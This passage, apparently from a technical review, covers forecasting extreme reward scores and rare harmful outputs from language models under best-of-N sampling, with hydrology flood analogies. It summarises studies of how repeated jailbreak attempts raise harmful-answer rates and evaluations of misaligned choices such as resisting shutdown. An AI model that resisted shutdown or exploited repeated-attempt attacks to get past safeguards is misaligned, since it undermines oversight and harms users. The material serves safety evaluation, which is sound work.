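These are good fits. In a large sample, an exactly exponential tail would reach only about 0.975 on the same measure, so the results favour a Gaussian tail over an exponential one. Li and colleagues also show histograms for nine other partial answers, with a Gaussian curve over the top 20%. The curve follows the bars in all nine, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed or has several peaks.

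But R² mostly reflects the many scores just inside the top fifth. A set of 5,000 scores has about five in the top 0.1%, the range that matters most at N = 1,000. It has only a 5% chance of containing any from the top 0.001%, which matters most at N = 100,000. The plots are therefore fair evidence for forecasts up to N of about 1,000, for one small model and one reward model, but almost no evidence for forecasts at N = 100,000.

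Results from other models suggest that fitting only the tail is wise. Jacobson and colleagues used 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt collection, with 960 scores for each of 100 prompts. In one test they fitted a Gaussian to all of the first 240 scores and used it to estimate the share of responses that would score higher than the best of those 240. The true share averages about 0.4%, but the Gaussian estimate was about 1.8%. On average, the upper tails were therefore much thinner than the fitted Gaussian implied, so such a fit would tend to forecast top scores that are too high.

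Skew is a likely reason. Raman and colleagues plotted scores for 12 pairs of language and reward models. The distributions were smooth with a few peaks, and some were skewed. For one pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the reward model ArmoRM, most prompts had a long tail of low scores and a short tail of high ones.

Jacobson and colleagues also tried other tails. They describe a plain exponential tail as far heavier than the distributions they observed. A generalized Pareto tail was less accurate than their preferred method at every sample size they tested.

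Rounding is also a problem. The scores were stored in a 16-bit format, so on average only 6–40% of the 960 values for a prompt were distinct. Every tail fit discussed so far treats scores as continuous, but the top 30 of 300 such scores may include only a few different values.

### A tail index for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues estimate a tail index, κ, separately for each prompt. They rescale scores so that the maximum possible is 1, and assume that the share of responses within u of that maximum is about u^(1/κ). They then estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score).

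They call the tail heavy when κ is large. About 32% of responses lie within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 2, compared with one in ten billion when κ = 0.1. The tail index is ξ = −κ, so the tails they call heavy have the most negative index and end at a finite maximum, unlike power laws.

The estimate depends on where the analyst puts the ceiling, a weakness it inherits from the Hill estimator. For the 30 highest painkiller scores, it gives κ = 0.14 if the assumed maximum score is 5 and 0.06 if it is 10. The analyst cannot tell from the 300 responses which ceiling is right, or whether there is one.

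Hsu and colleagues estimate κ from the top scores, using as many as the square root of the sample size, so 300 responses would give 17 scores and a standard error of about a quarter of κ. They warn that estimates from fewer than 50 responses can be noisy and that the method can give misleading estimates for distributions with several peaks. They found that κ varied widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. Sampling error accounts for some of that spread, since each estimate used only 32 scores, but if most of it reflects real differences between prompts, pooling them under a common ξ would be a mistake for these reward models.

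The adaptive method uses κ to set how heavily it relies on the score. It picks a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. The probability of picking a response rises exponentially with its score when κ is small, and only linearly when κ is large. If the exponential is steep, the method is close to ordinary best-of-N. In experiments with N up to 1,024, the true reward of ordinary best-of-N often rose and then fell, while the adaptive method usually avoided the fall. These results support the selection rule but don't test whether κ predicts the top score.

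### How exceptional is the best score so far?

Jacobson and colleagues directly tested several estimators on a simpler question than the developer's. Each estimator used between 15 and 240 scores to estimate the share of the base policy's responses that would score below the best response in the sample. This share is the best response's quantile, u, and it determines how much further sampling could help.

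For each prompt, they drew the scores from one half of the pool and used the other 480 to measure the true share. They corrected each estimator's average bias using other prompts. The table gives the remaining typical errors in percentage points. For comparison, the first row gives the calculated error from always guessing N/(N + 1) for the best of N scores, regardless of their values.

| Method | 15 scores | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
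|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that ignores the scores | 5.97 | 3.22 | 1.71 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian | 5.46 | 2.93 | 1.57 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Kernel density | 5.40 | 2.85 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 5.64 | 2.96 | 1.52 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Shifted exponential | 5.27 | 2.71 | 1.42 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The best method reduces the error by only 9–17% compared with ignoring the scores. Noise in the 480 held-out scores adds some error to every row, but it is a small part of the total for the smaller samples. The mixture of two Gaussians, which resembles the assumption in Faria and Smith's approximation, was the worst of the fitted methods with 15 scores and the best with 240. Fifteen scores are too few to fit its five parameters well.

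Jacobson and colleagues chose the shifted exponential, which does well at most sample sizes. This method raises e to the power of each score and fits an exponential distribution to the results above the median. This implies an extremely thin tail for the original scores, because the chance of exceeding a score x falls like exp(−c·eˣ) for some constant c.

That tail works well for judging the best of the scores already sampled, but it would be a poor choice for the developer's forecasts, which extrapolate beyond those scores. If the scores are standard Gaussian, its forecast of the expected top score at N = 100,000 is about 3.05 even with unlimited data, while the true value is 4.38.

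### Forecasts that decide where to sample

Other tests use a forecast to divide a fixed number of samples among several prompts or partial answers, then check whether the final scores improve. Raman and colleagues give an example of why this can help. One prompt yields a good answer on 95% of draws and another on 5%, and there are 50 draws to divide between them. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts with a good answer is 1.72. If each prompt gets 10 draws first, and any prompt that still lacks a good answer gets the remaining 30, the expected number is 1.87.

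The experiments used batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 draws per prompt. Each prompt first got 90 draws. The method then smoothed the observed scores with kernel density estimation, forecast how much each further draw would raise a prompt's top score, and assigned the batch's remaining 150 draws where the forecast gains were largest.

Across the 12 model pairs, the median chance of beating an even split ranged from 54% to 62%, where 50% would mean no advantage. With a budget of 120 draws per prompt, the method did about as well as an even split with 150. That is a useful reduction, but no prompt could receive more than 240 draws in total, less than three times its first sample. The results are therefore not evidence that kernel density forecasts work at 333 times the sample size.

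Jacobson and colleagues measured how many extra responses are needed when forecasts are imperfect. Their system draws one batch of responses and uses the scores to decide whether to draw a second. When time was not a concern, it matched the average rank achieved by best-of-40 with 10% fewer responses. Given the true rank of the first batch's best score, it would have needed 25% fewer. Uncertainty about the distribution therefore eliminated more than half of the possible reduction, even though they trained another model on other prompts to improve the estimates.

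Li and colleagues use their Gaussian-tail forecast to search among partial answers, each consisting of the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). For a budget of N = 1,000, the search works as follows:

1. Draw 65 complete answers and keep the openings of the eight with the highest scores.
2. Complete each opening 65 times and forecast its top score at N = 1,000.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest forecast.

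The top tenth of 65 scores contains six or seven values. Even if the tail is exactly Gaussian, a forecast from those values has a typical error of roughly 0.7 standard deviations at N = 1,000. If the whole distribution were Gaussian, fitting all 65 scores would reduce the error to about 0.3. The pilot sample grows with the budget, roughly as (ln N)³/5. At N = 100,000 this formula gives 305 pilot samples, almost exactly the number the developer has. However, the largest budget in the experiments was 1,000.

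The search scored higher than ordinary best-of-N at every budget on three sets of competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), with two language models. The size of the gain is less clear. For the smaller model on AIME 2024, one passage gives the search a total of 120.2 at N = 1,000, against 92.9 for best-of-N, but another gives the search 133.9 at N = 500, and doubling the budget should not lower the total. These totals are sums of reward-model scores, so they don't show whether the search solved more problems.

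When the search picked the opening with the highest average score, its total at N = 500 was 61.5, compared with 91.2 when it picked the opening with the highest forecast. The upper tail of about 50 scores evidently contains useful information that the average misses. This comparison doesn't test whether a simpler rule, such as picking the opening with the highest score so far, would do as well as the forecast.

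A search can succeed with inaccurate forecasts, because its choice depends only on how the forecasts rank the openings. If every forecast were too low by the same amount, the search would still choose the same opening. The developer, however, needs the forecast itself to be accurate, and Li and colleagues report how well the search performed, not how far the forecasts were from the top scores at larger N.

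That error could be measured with existing responses. Hsu and colleagues generated 12,600 responses to each of 805 prompts for one experiment. An analyst could draw 300 scores per prompt, forecast the expected top score at N = 1,000 and 10,000, and compare the forecasts with exact finite-sample estimates from the remaining scores. At N = 10,000, each estimate would depend mostly on a single response, but rescaling the scores and averaging the errors over all 805 prompts would still reveal any consistent bias. Testing forecasts for N = 100,000 in the same way would require at least eight times as many responses per prompt.

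## How well have forecasts of rare harms worked?

None of the 300 painkiller responses names a dangerous dose, so the harm data are 300 zeros. A tail fit needs high values to extrapolate from, and these data have none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harm, and lowering that bound by ordinary sampling takes many more responses. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable estimate of a probability near one in 100,000 may take about a million responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of realistic deployment traffic also loses resolution as a behaviour becomes rare.

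Researchers have made more progress by studying many queries together. A single response is either harmful or not, but a query's probability of producing a harmful response can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The probabilities for a few hundred queries form a distribution whose upper tail analysts can extrapolate.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues call this probability, p, the query's *elicitation probability*. They transform it to ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper limit. A p of one in a million gives ψ = −2.6, and a p of 0.99 gives ψ = 4.6. With n evaluation queries, the forecast for N deployment queries works as follows:

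1. Estimate p for each evaluation query and convert it to ψ.
2. Take the ten highest values of ψ and note the share S of queries at or above each one.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S = 1/N, solve for ψ and convert back to p. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the N queries.

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million for the riskiest query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, p is 0.002 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

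In the threshold method's terms, the straight line fixes the tail index of ψ at zero. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law as training effort grows, and searching more queries resembles adding effort. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it. The line also implies that the worst query's p approaches 1 as N grows, so if a safety filter kept every query's p below 1%, the forecast would eventually be far too high.

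### From 1,000 queries to 90,000

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each, and targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained models behind them. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually defined p as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's word probabilities without sampling. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian to all the values of ψ, which they call the log-normal method.

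The table gives mean absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest values | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. The method is therefore often useful but occasionally very wrong. Some error is unavoidable because the riskiest of N queries varies from one set to the next.

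The line underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. But the line's forecasts were also biased, since they were too high about two thirds of the time. In a later experiment, the overestimates grew as the extrapolation got longer, as would be expected if the true tail of ψ were lighter than exponential.

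The second row of the table shows errors in forecasting the *behaviour frequency*, Jones and colleagues' term for the share of queries that routinely produce the behaviour. They set thresholds for p between 0.1 and 0.9 and made forecasts only when no evaluation query exceeded the threshold. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the line's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal fit's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. A larger sample estimates the middle of the distribution more precisely, but that doesn't help if the assumed tail is wrong. Averaging the line's forecasts over many evaluation sets halved its error, so much of that error came from chance differences in the ten highest values.

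The third row is the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful response when each query gets one response. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the error rose only from 1.1 at N = 10,000 to 1.4 at N = 500,000.

A smaller experiment came closer to how a developer would measure harm. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. Extrapolated forecasts of the highest p among 1,000 to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for the plug-in forecast, which uses the highest p in the evaluation set. However, even an evaluation set of 100 queries requires 10,000 responses, at 100 per query.

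The line's advantage over the log-normal fit was less consistent for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting shutdown. Here, 100,000 system prompts replaced the queries, and p was the probability of choosing the misaligned answer. For single questions, the average error in the highest p was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When Jones and colleagues summarised p over sets of ten questions, the errors were 0.07 and 0.06, respectively.

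They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating test queries on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to the choice of evaluation set, and that the set may not reach the extreme tail. They give no confidence intervals, and they tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, always with evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps an extreme-value forecasting method fixed and instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst case.

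### Measuring a probability of one in 10,000

A forecast across queries needs a good estimate of p for each query, and the probability of one fixed sentence is a crude substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer using *importance sampling*. They draw responses from a version of the model altered to produce harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration.

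The correction weights each response by w, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the average of w·h over the samples is an unbiased estimate of p.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's responses is harmful, and half of the altered model's responses are. If the alteration makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, so the average of w·h is about 250/(5,000 × 500), or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would include no harmful responses 95% of the time.

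Real weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise. The worst case occurs when the original model sometimes produces a kind of harm that the altered one almost never does. A typical sample would then contain none of it, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of a problem. Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch by using a tenth of the queries to choose the settings that bring the altered model closest to the ideal sampling distribution.

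A test of the method used 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. It began with 10,000 randomly drawn responses to each request, which showed how much a single response can miss. When they answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random draws, they gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of the requests, respectively. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

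Importance sampling generally matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The check is weak at that level, because a query with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful response yields none in 10,000 draws 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left queries with no harmful response out of the comparison, which biases the remaining brute-force estimates upward. Some of their importance sampling estimates are far lower, down to five in a trillion, and direct sampling could not confirm those.

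The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it. It also inherits the mistakes of the program that labels responses as harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the original model instead of the altered one, concentrating on partial responses that seem likely to become harmful.

### From known queries to new ones

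An accurate estimate of p for one wording may be a poor guide to p for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewrites often changed p by several orders of magnitude. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 draws to 11% of the originals and 61% of the riskiest rewrites, one per request. A developer who measured p for one version of the painkiller question would therefore need to test other wordings.

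To forecast risk on new queries, Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewrites at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with p at most τ, the chance that at least one of N new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^N.

The paper presents this as a use of extreme value theory, but according to its appendix, the analysis does not rely on the limiting distributions. It applies the plug-in estimator to queries, so it assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the worst one in the evaluation set.

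The forecasts matched the deployment queries well. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and the split apparently separated individual rewrites, not the original requests. If so, nearly every request appeared in both sets, because each had 25 rewrites. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of p could improve Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. Using the estimates that way would test them more stringently.

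### How many queries stay untouched?

If an attacker can try each request N times, the share of requests that still produce no harmful response depends on the requests with the smallest p, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolate the opposite end of the distribution.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution across queries. This is a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). A query with probability p stays untouched through N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the untouched share,

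[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

and for large N the second factor is close to N^(−α). The exponent has a simple explanation. After N attempts, the untouched queries are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and under a beta distribution their share is proportional to N^(−α). Equivalently, 1/p has a power-law tail with tail index 1/α.

The analyst estimates α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of harmful responses to each query. The preferred forecast for N attempts per query multiplies the observed share of queries with no harmful response after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If that share is 25% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is 10% after 1,000 attempts and 1.6% after 100,000.

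Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. Forecasts of the success rate at N = 1,000 from n = 100 attempts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. A plug-in forecast, which treats each request's observed rate as its true p, had an error of 12.04 points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the new method, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.

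The plug-in forecast does badly because it treats every query with no harmful response in 100 attempts as permanently safe. The new method's errors look larger when measured by the share of queries that still have no harmful response, rather than by the success rate. In one case the true success rate was 88.6% and the forecast was 82.5%, so the forecast share of queries with no harmful response was about one and a half times the true share. In another, the true success rate was 99.97% and the forecast was 99.71%, so the forecast share was roughly ten times the true share.

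Much smaller samples gave usable results. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. With about 800 attempts in total, making ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave an error of 3.0 points, slightly lower than making five on each of 159 or 20 on each of 40.

All these forecasts average over requests and reach at most about ten times the number of attempts in the main test. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 cases. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining errors underestimated the success rate more often than they overestimated it, but have not explained why.

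The law also assumes repeated attempts on the same query. If each attempt used a new random query, the chance of getting no harmful response would fall much faster.

### Rare successes follow the same mathematics

Programmers and mathematicians ask a similar question about rare but desirable outcomes. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over problems. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also fit a beta distribution to the success rates.

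The most common earlier approach was to fit a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues note that the points on such a curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that their noise varies with k. A power law may also appear only at values of k larger than those in the data. The extended line can also predict pass rates above 100%.

They tested their method on coding problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using existing collections with 10,000 attempts per problem. When the method was limited to 10,000 attempts in total, roughly 80 per problem, its predictions were closer to the measured rates than those of the straight line or an earlier beta fit. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other two methods'.

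Part of the improvement may come from how their method allocates samples, as it keeps sampling the problems with the fewest successes so far. At large k, it matters a great deal whether a hard problem's success rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million, but hardly at all whether an easy problem's rate is 25% or 75%. In a simulation with one very hard problem among many easy ones, this strategy clearly beat an even split. When most problems are hard, it gains little because both strategies allocate samples in much the same way.

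Forecasts are less reliable when some problems are impossible. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the problems had a 30% success rate and half could never succeed, so pass@k could not rise above 50%. With too few attempts on the impossible problems, the fit could not distinguish them from hard ones, and its forecasts were too high. A beta distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a separate share of queries that never produce harm, but a query with no harmful response in 100 attempts could either belong to that share or produce harm only rarely.

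### What other prompts add to a clean sample

The developer can use these models to take other prompts into account. Suppose p for comparable medical questions follows a beta distribution with a known α and a small β. After 300 clean responses to the painkiller question, the chance that another N are all clean is about [300/(300 + N)]^α. The table gives the chance of at least one harmful response among those N.

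| α | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 30% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 76% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |

Without data from other prompts, the 300 clean responses are compatible with almost any risk at N = 100,000. Data from comparable prompts can narrow that range, but the estimate depends heavily on how many prompts are completely safe. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the risk is 90% if no prompt is completely safe. If 90% of prompts are completely safe, the risk drops to 1.7%, because the clean sample then makes it very likely that the painkiller question is one of them.

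### Harm in the batch and harm in the chosen response

None of these methods uses the reward model's score. They estimate the risk for a single response or a whole batch, and the batch risk is only an upper limit on the expected harm of the chosen response.

Importance sampling could also help the developer learn how harmful responses rank by score, because it produces some to score. If u is a response's quantile among the base policy's scores, the expected harm of the chosen response is N times the average of w·h·u^(N−1). At N = 100,000, only harmful responses in roughly the top 0.01% of scores contribute noticeably. If all the harmful responses scored below 2.9, the highest score in the original 300, best-of-100,000 would almost never return a response like them. If some scored higher, the developer would again need to know how far the score's tail extends.

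## Why have flood and rainfall forecasts failed?

Hydrologists have extrapolated tails for long enough to see some of their forecasts fail. An engineer designing a flood wall needs to know the flow the river exceeds on average once in 100 or 1,000 years, but usually has only a few decades of measurements. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, say that records of only ten years are common and records of more than 50 are rare.

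Estimating the 100-year flood from 30 years of data requires as much extrapolation as forecasting the best of N = 1,000 responses from the developer's 300. The 1,000-year flood corresponds to N = 10,000, and the 10,000-year flood to N = 100,000. Hydrologists often fit a GEV distribution to the highest value of each year, so 30 years give them 30 block maxima, twice as many as the developer gets by dividing the 300 responses into blocks of 20.

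### Short records

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013), in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, fitted a GEV to the wettest day of each year at 15,137 rain gauges around the world. They used L-moments, which are equivalent to probability-weighted moments. The estimates of ξ depended on the length of the record:

| Length of record | Gauges | Average ξ | Standard deviation of ξ | Share with ξ at or below zero |
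|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 years | 1,161 | 0.077 | 0.141 | 28% |
| 71–80 years | 1,467 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 16% |
| 101–110 years | 1,132 | 0.110 | 0.096 | 12% |
| 121 years or more | 480 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 9% |

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis found the same pattern when they cut 5,049 long records into pieces of 10 to 115 years, so it doesn't arise simply because the longest records come from places with heavier tails. They extrapolated that infinitely long records would give an average ξ of 0.114 with a standard deviation of 0.045. Nearly every gauge would then have a ξ between 0 and 0.23, so most of the negative estimates were due to sampling error.

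Errors in the shape parameter ξ can greatly change a rainfall forecast. For a gauge with average location and scale, ξ = 0.114 gives a 1,000-year daily rainfall of about 250 mm. An estimate of −0.1, which is not unusual from a short record, lowers this to about 150 mm.

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis propose a correction for a record of n years:

corrected ξ = 0.114 + (0.045/s)(estimated ξ − m),

where m = 0.114 − 0.69·n^(−0.98) is the average estimate at that length and s = 0.045 + 1.27·n^(−0.70) is the standard deviation. For 15 years and an estimate of −0.04, the developer's figure from 15 block maxima, the corrected value is +0.09. The formula gives the corrected estimates a realistic spread across gauges, but it is not the best guess for any one gauge. A Bayesian calculation with the same numbers would give about 0.11, almost ignoring the local data.

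Threshold fits to short records also systematically underestimate extreme rainfall unless the GPD's shape parameter is corrected. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) provides formulas for this correction.

Best-of-N forecasts have the same problem, since 300 responses are a short record. The corrections above are for rainfall, so a developer cannot apply them to reward scores, but a similar survey could be done with pools like the 12,600 responses per prompt that Hsu and colleagues generated.

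### The wrong family

Many engineers fixed ξ at zero, which gives the Gumbel distribution, instead of estimating it. Sisson and colleagues attribute this partly to tradition and partly to the many well-known distributions that have a Gumbel limit.

In December 1999 a storm hit the coastal state of Vargas in Venezuela. *Dragon-kings* (2012) reports that the airport at Maiquetía recorded 120, 410.4 and 290 mm of rain on three successive days. The previous highest daily total since 1961 was 140 mm. Landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people.

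Sisson and colleagues compared what different models would have forecast from the annual maxima before the storm. They did the same for Lake Managua in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch in 1998 brought more than twice the previous record volume of water. The table gives each event's estimated return period in years.

| Model | Vargas, 1999 | Lake Managua, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, maximum likelihood | 17,600,000 | 824,000 |
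| Gumbel, Bayesian | 2,170,000 | 343,000 |
| GEV, maximum likelihood | 4,280 | 916 |
| GEV, Bayesian | 660 | 311 |

Estimating ξ made by far the largest difference. The Bayesian forecasts average the chance of the event over all the parameter values compatible with the record. Suppose two tails fit the record equally well, but one gives the event a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other gives it 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail.

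The Gumbel distribution can fail even when it is the correct limit. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis took a distribution that describes daily rainfall well and has a Gumbel limit, and calculated how its maximum is distributed over 87 rainy days, the number in a typical year. The best-fitting GEV had ξ = 0.10, whereas a Gumbel has ξ = 0. The Gumbel fit severely underestimated the rarest rainfall, and convergence was still unsatisfactory for the maximum of ten million values.

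Using daily data from Vargas instead of annual maxima reduced the return period further, to 260 years. Allowing the wet and dry seasons to have different tails halved it to 130 years. This two-season model, introduced in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003), gave such a storm roughly a one in three chance of occurring within 50 years.

These fits exclude the 1999 storm, but the analysts chose the models after it happened. The results are therefore strong evidence against the Gumbel forecasts but much weaker evidence that the Bayesian ones are accurate. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, whose airport had no such disaster in its record, the 1,000-year daily rainfall is estimated at 312 mm with a Gumbel fit and 1,404 mm with a Bayesian GEV. Sisson and colleagues concede that recommending the more cautious model is easy when someone else has to pay for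 the construction.

Adding the 1999 storm to the two-season model lowers the return period from 130 years to 70. But Belzile and Davison point out that when a record ends with the disaster that prompted the analysis, the model will exaggerate the risk unless it accounts for why the record ended there. A developer who samples until an alarming score appears and then fits a tail would make the same mistake, but can avoid it by fixing the sample size n in advance.

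Fixing ξ is also risky for best-of-N, though with Gaussian scores the error is in the opposite direction. The developer can average over all the tail shapes that fit the data, as hydrologists do, but has no reason to adopt their preference for heavier tails.

### Missing history

In July 2021 a flood on the Ahr, a small river in western Germany, killed 134 people. Until then, the highest flow measured at the Altenahr gauge had been 236 cubic metres per second (m³/s), in 2016. Engineers had estimated the 100-year flood at 241 m³/s, according to the local yearbook article *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023).

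The 2021 Ahr flood destroyed the gauge before the water peaked, so Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) assumed a peak of 1,090 m³/s in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*. This was within the range that other researchers had reconstructed from high-water marks. They first fitted a GEV to the 74 annual maxima from 1946 to 2019. It matched those maxima very well, with ξ = 0.06, but gave the 2021 flood a return period of over 100 million years.

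Yet the river had probably been that high before. Marks on buildings suggest a peak of about 1,090 m³/s in 1804, with a range of 850 to 1,440, and about 500 m³/s in 1910. Vorogushyn and colleagues added these and three smaller historical floods as follows:

1. Draw a value for each historical peak from its range of uncertainty.
2. Treat the lowest of the five as a threshold, and assume that people would have recorded any flood above it.
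3. Fill the years without measurements with random draws from the measured peaks below the threshold.
4. Fit a GEV to the extended record, and repeat the process 10,000 times.

They also started the record some years before the great flood of 1804, because starting it with that flood would make great floods look too frequent. The next table compares the results.

| | Measurements only | With historical floods | 90% interval |
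|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 | about 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 100-year flood, m³/s | 227 | 315 | 269 to 365 |
| 1,000-year flood, m³/s | 322 | 609 | 465 to 795 |
| Return period of the 2021 flood, years | over 100 million | 8,663 | 2,645 to 58,731 |

Including five old floods shortened the estimated return period by a factor of more than 10,000. Even the new estimate is probably too long. If it were right, the chance of two or more floods of this size in 218 years would be about one in 3,000. Those 218 years begin and end with a flood, which exaggerates how often such floods occur, but the river's sediments also suggest that they recur. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events* describes deposits from 1804, 1910 and 2021, and from an unknown flood about 1,500 years ago.

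Best-of-N forecasts share this fault only if the developer ignores existing evidence, such as logs from earlier tests, which may contain responses that scored far above 2.9. As with the old floods, the developer can use the logs only after working out how many responses they cover and the score above which every response was recorded. The logs must also come from the same model and prompt. Unlike hydrologists, who cannot take new measurements of the Ahr in 1850, the developer can also draw another 3,000 responses.

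Just as a flood can destroy the gauge that would have recorded it, a scoring program can crash or time out on unusually long responses. If the developer discards those responses, the sample could lose the ones that matter most at large N.

### Mixed causes

Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that a single GEV distribution cannot describe the Ahr's floods. Most of the river's annual maxima occur in winter, but the 1804, 1910 and 2021 floods were all in summer. The many small winter floods dominate the fit, which then misses the largest summer floods.

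Similarly, annual flood peaks in the United States tend to come in winter or spring, but the most extreme floods nearly always come in the warm season, according to PreventionWeb's *USA meteorological culprits behind strange and deadly floods*. Mountain thunderstorms cause many of the extreme floods in the West, and tropical cyclones cause many of those near the eastern coast.

When floods have independent causes, the yearly rates from each cause add. Suppose snowmelt pushes a river above 100 + d m³/s on average exp(−d/20) times a year, and summer storms do so 0.02·exp(−d/100) times a year. Storm floods above 100 m³/s occur on average once in 50 years, but their sizes vary five times as much as those of snowmelt floods.

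| | Snowmelt only | Snowmelt and storms |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood, m³/s | 192 | 213 |
| 1,000-year flood, m³/s | 238 | 400 |
| 10,000-year flood, m³/s | 284 | 630 |

The storms hardly affect the 100-year flood, but they determine the 1,000-year one. A 30-year record has a 55% chance of containing no storm flood above 100 m³/s, in which case an analyst would see what looks like a pure snowmelt tail. Both tails in this example have ξ = 0, so the record can mislead the analyst even without a power-law tail.

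The Vargas rainfall also appears to be a mixture. *Dragon-kings* describes an analysis in which Süveges and Davison sorted the heavy rainfall since 1961 into three types. Two types last a single day, and their rainfall amounts have an upper limit. The third consists of longer wet spells, and its amounts have a heavy tail.

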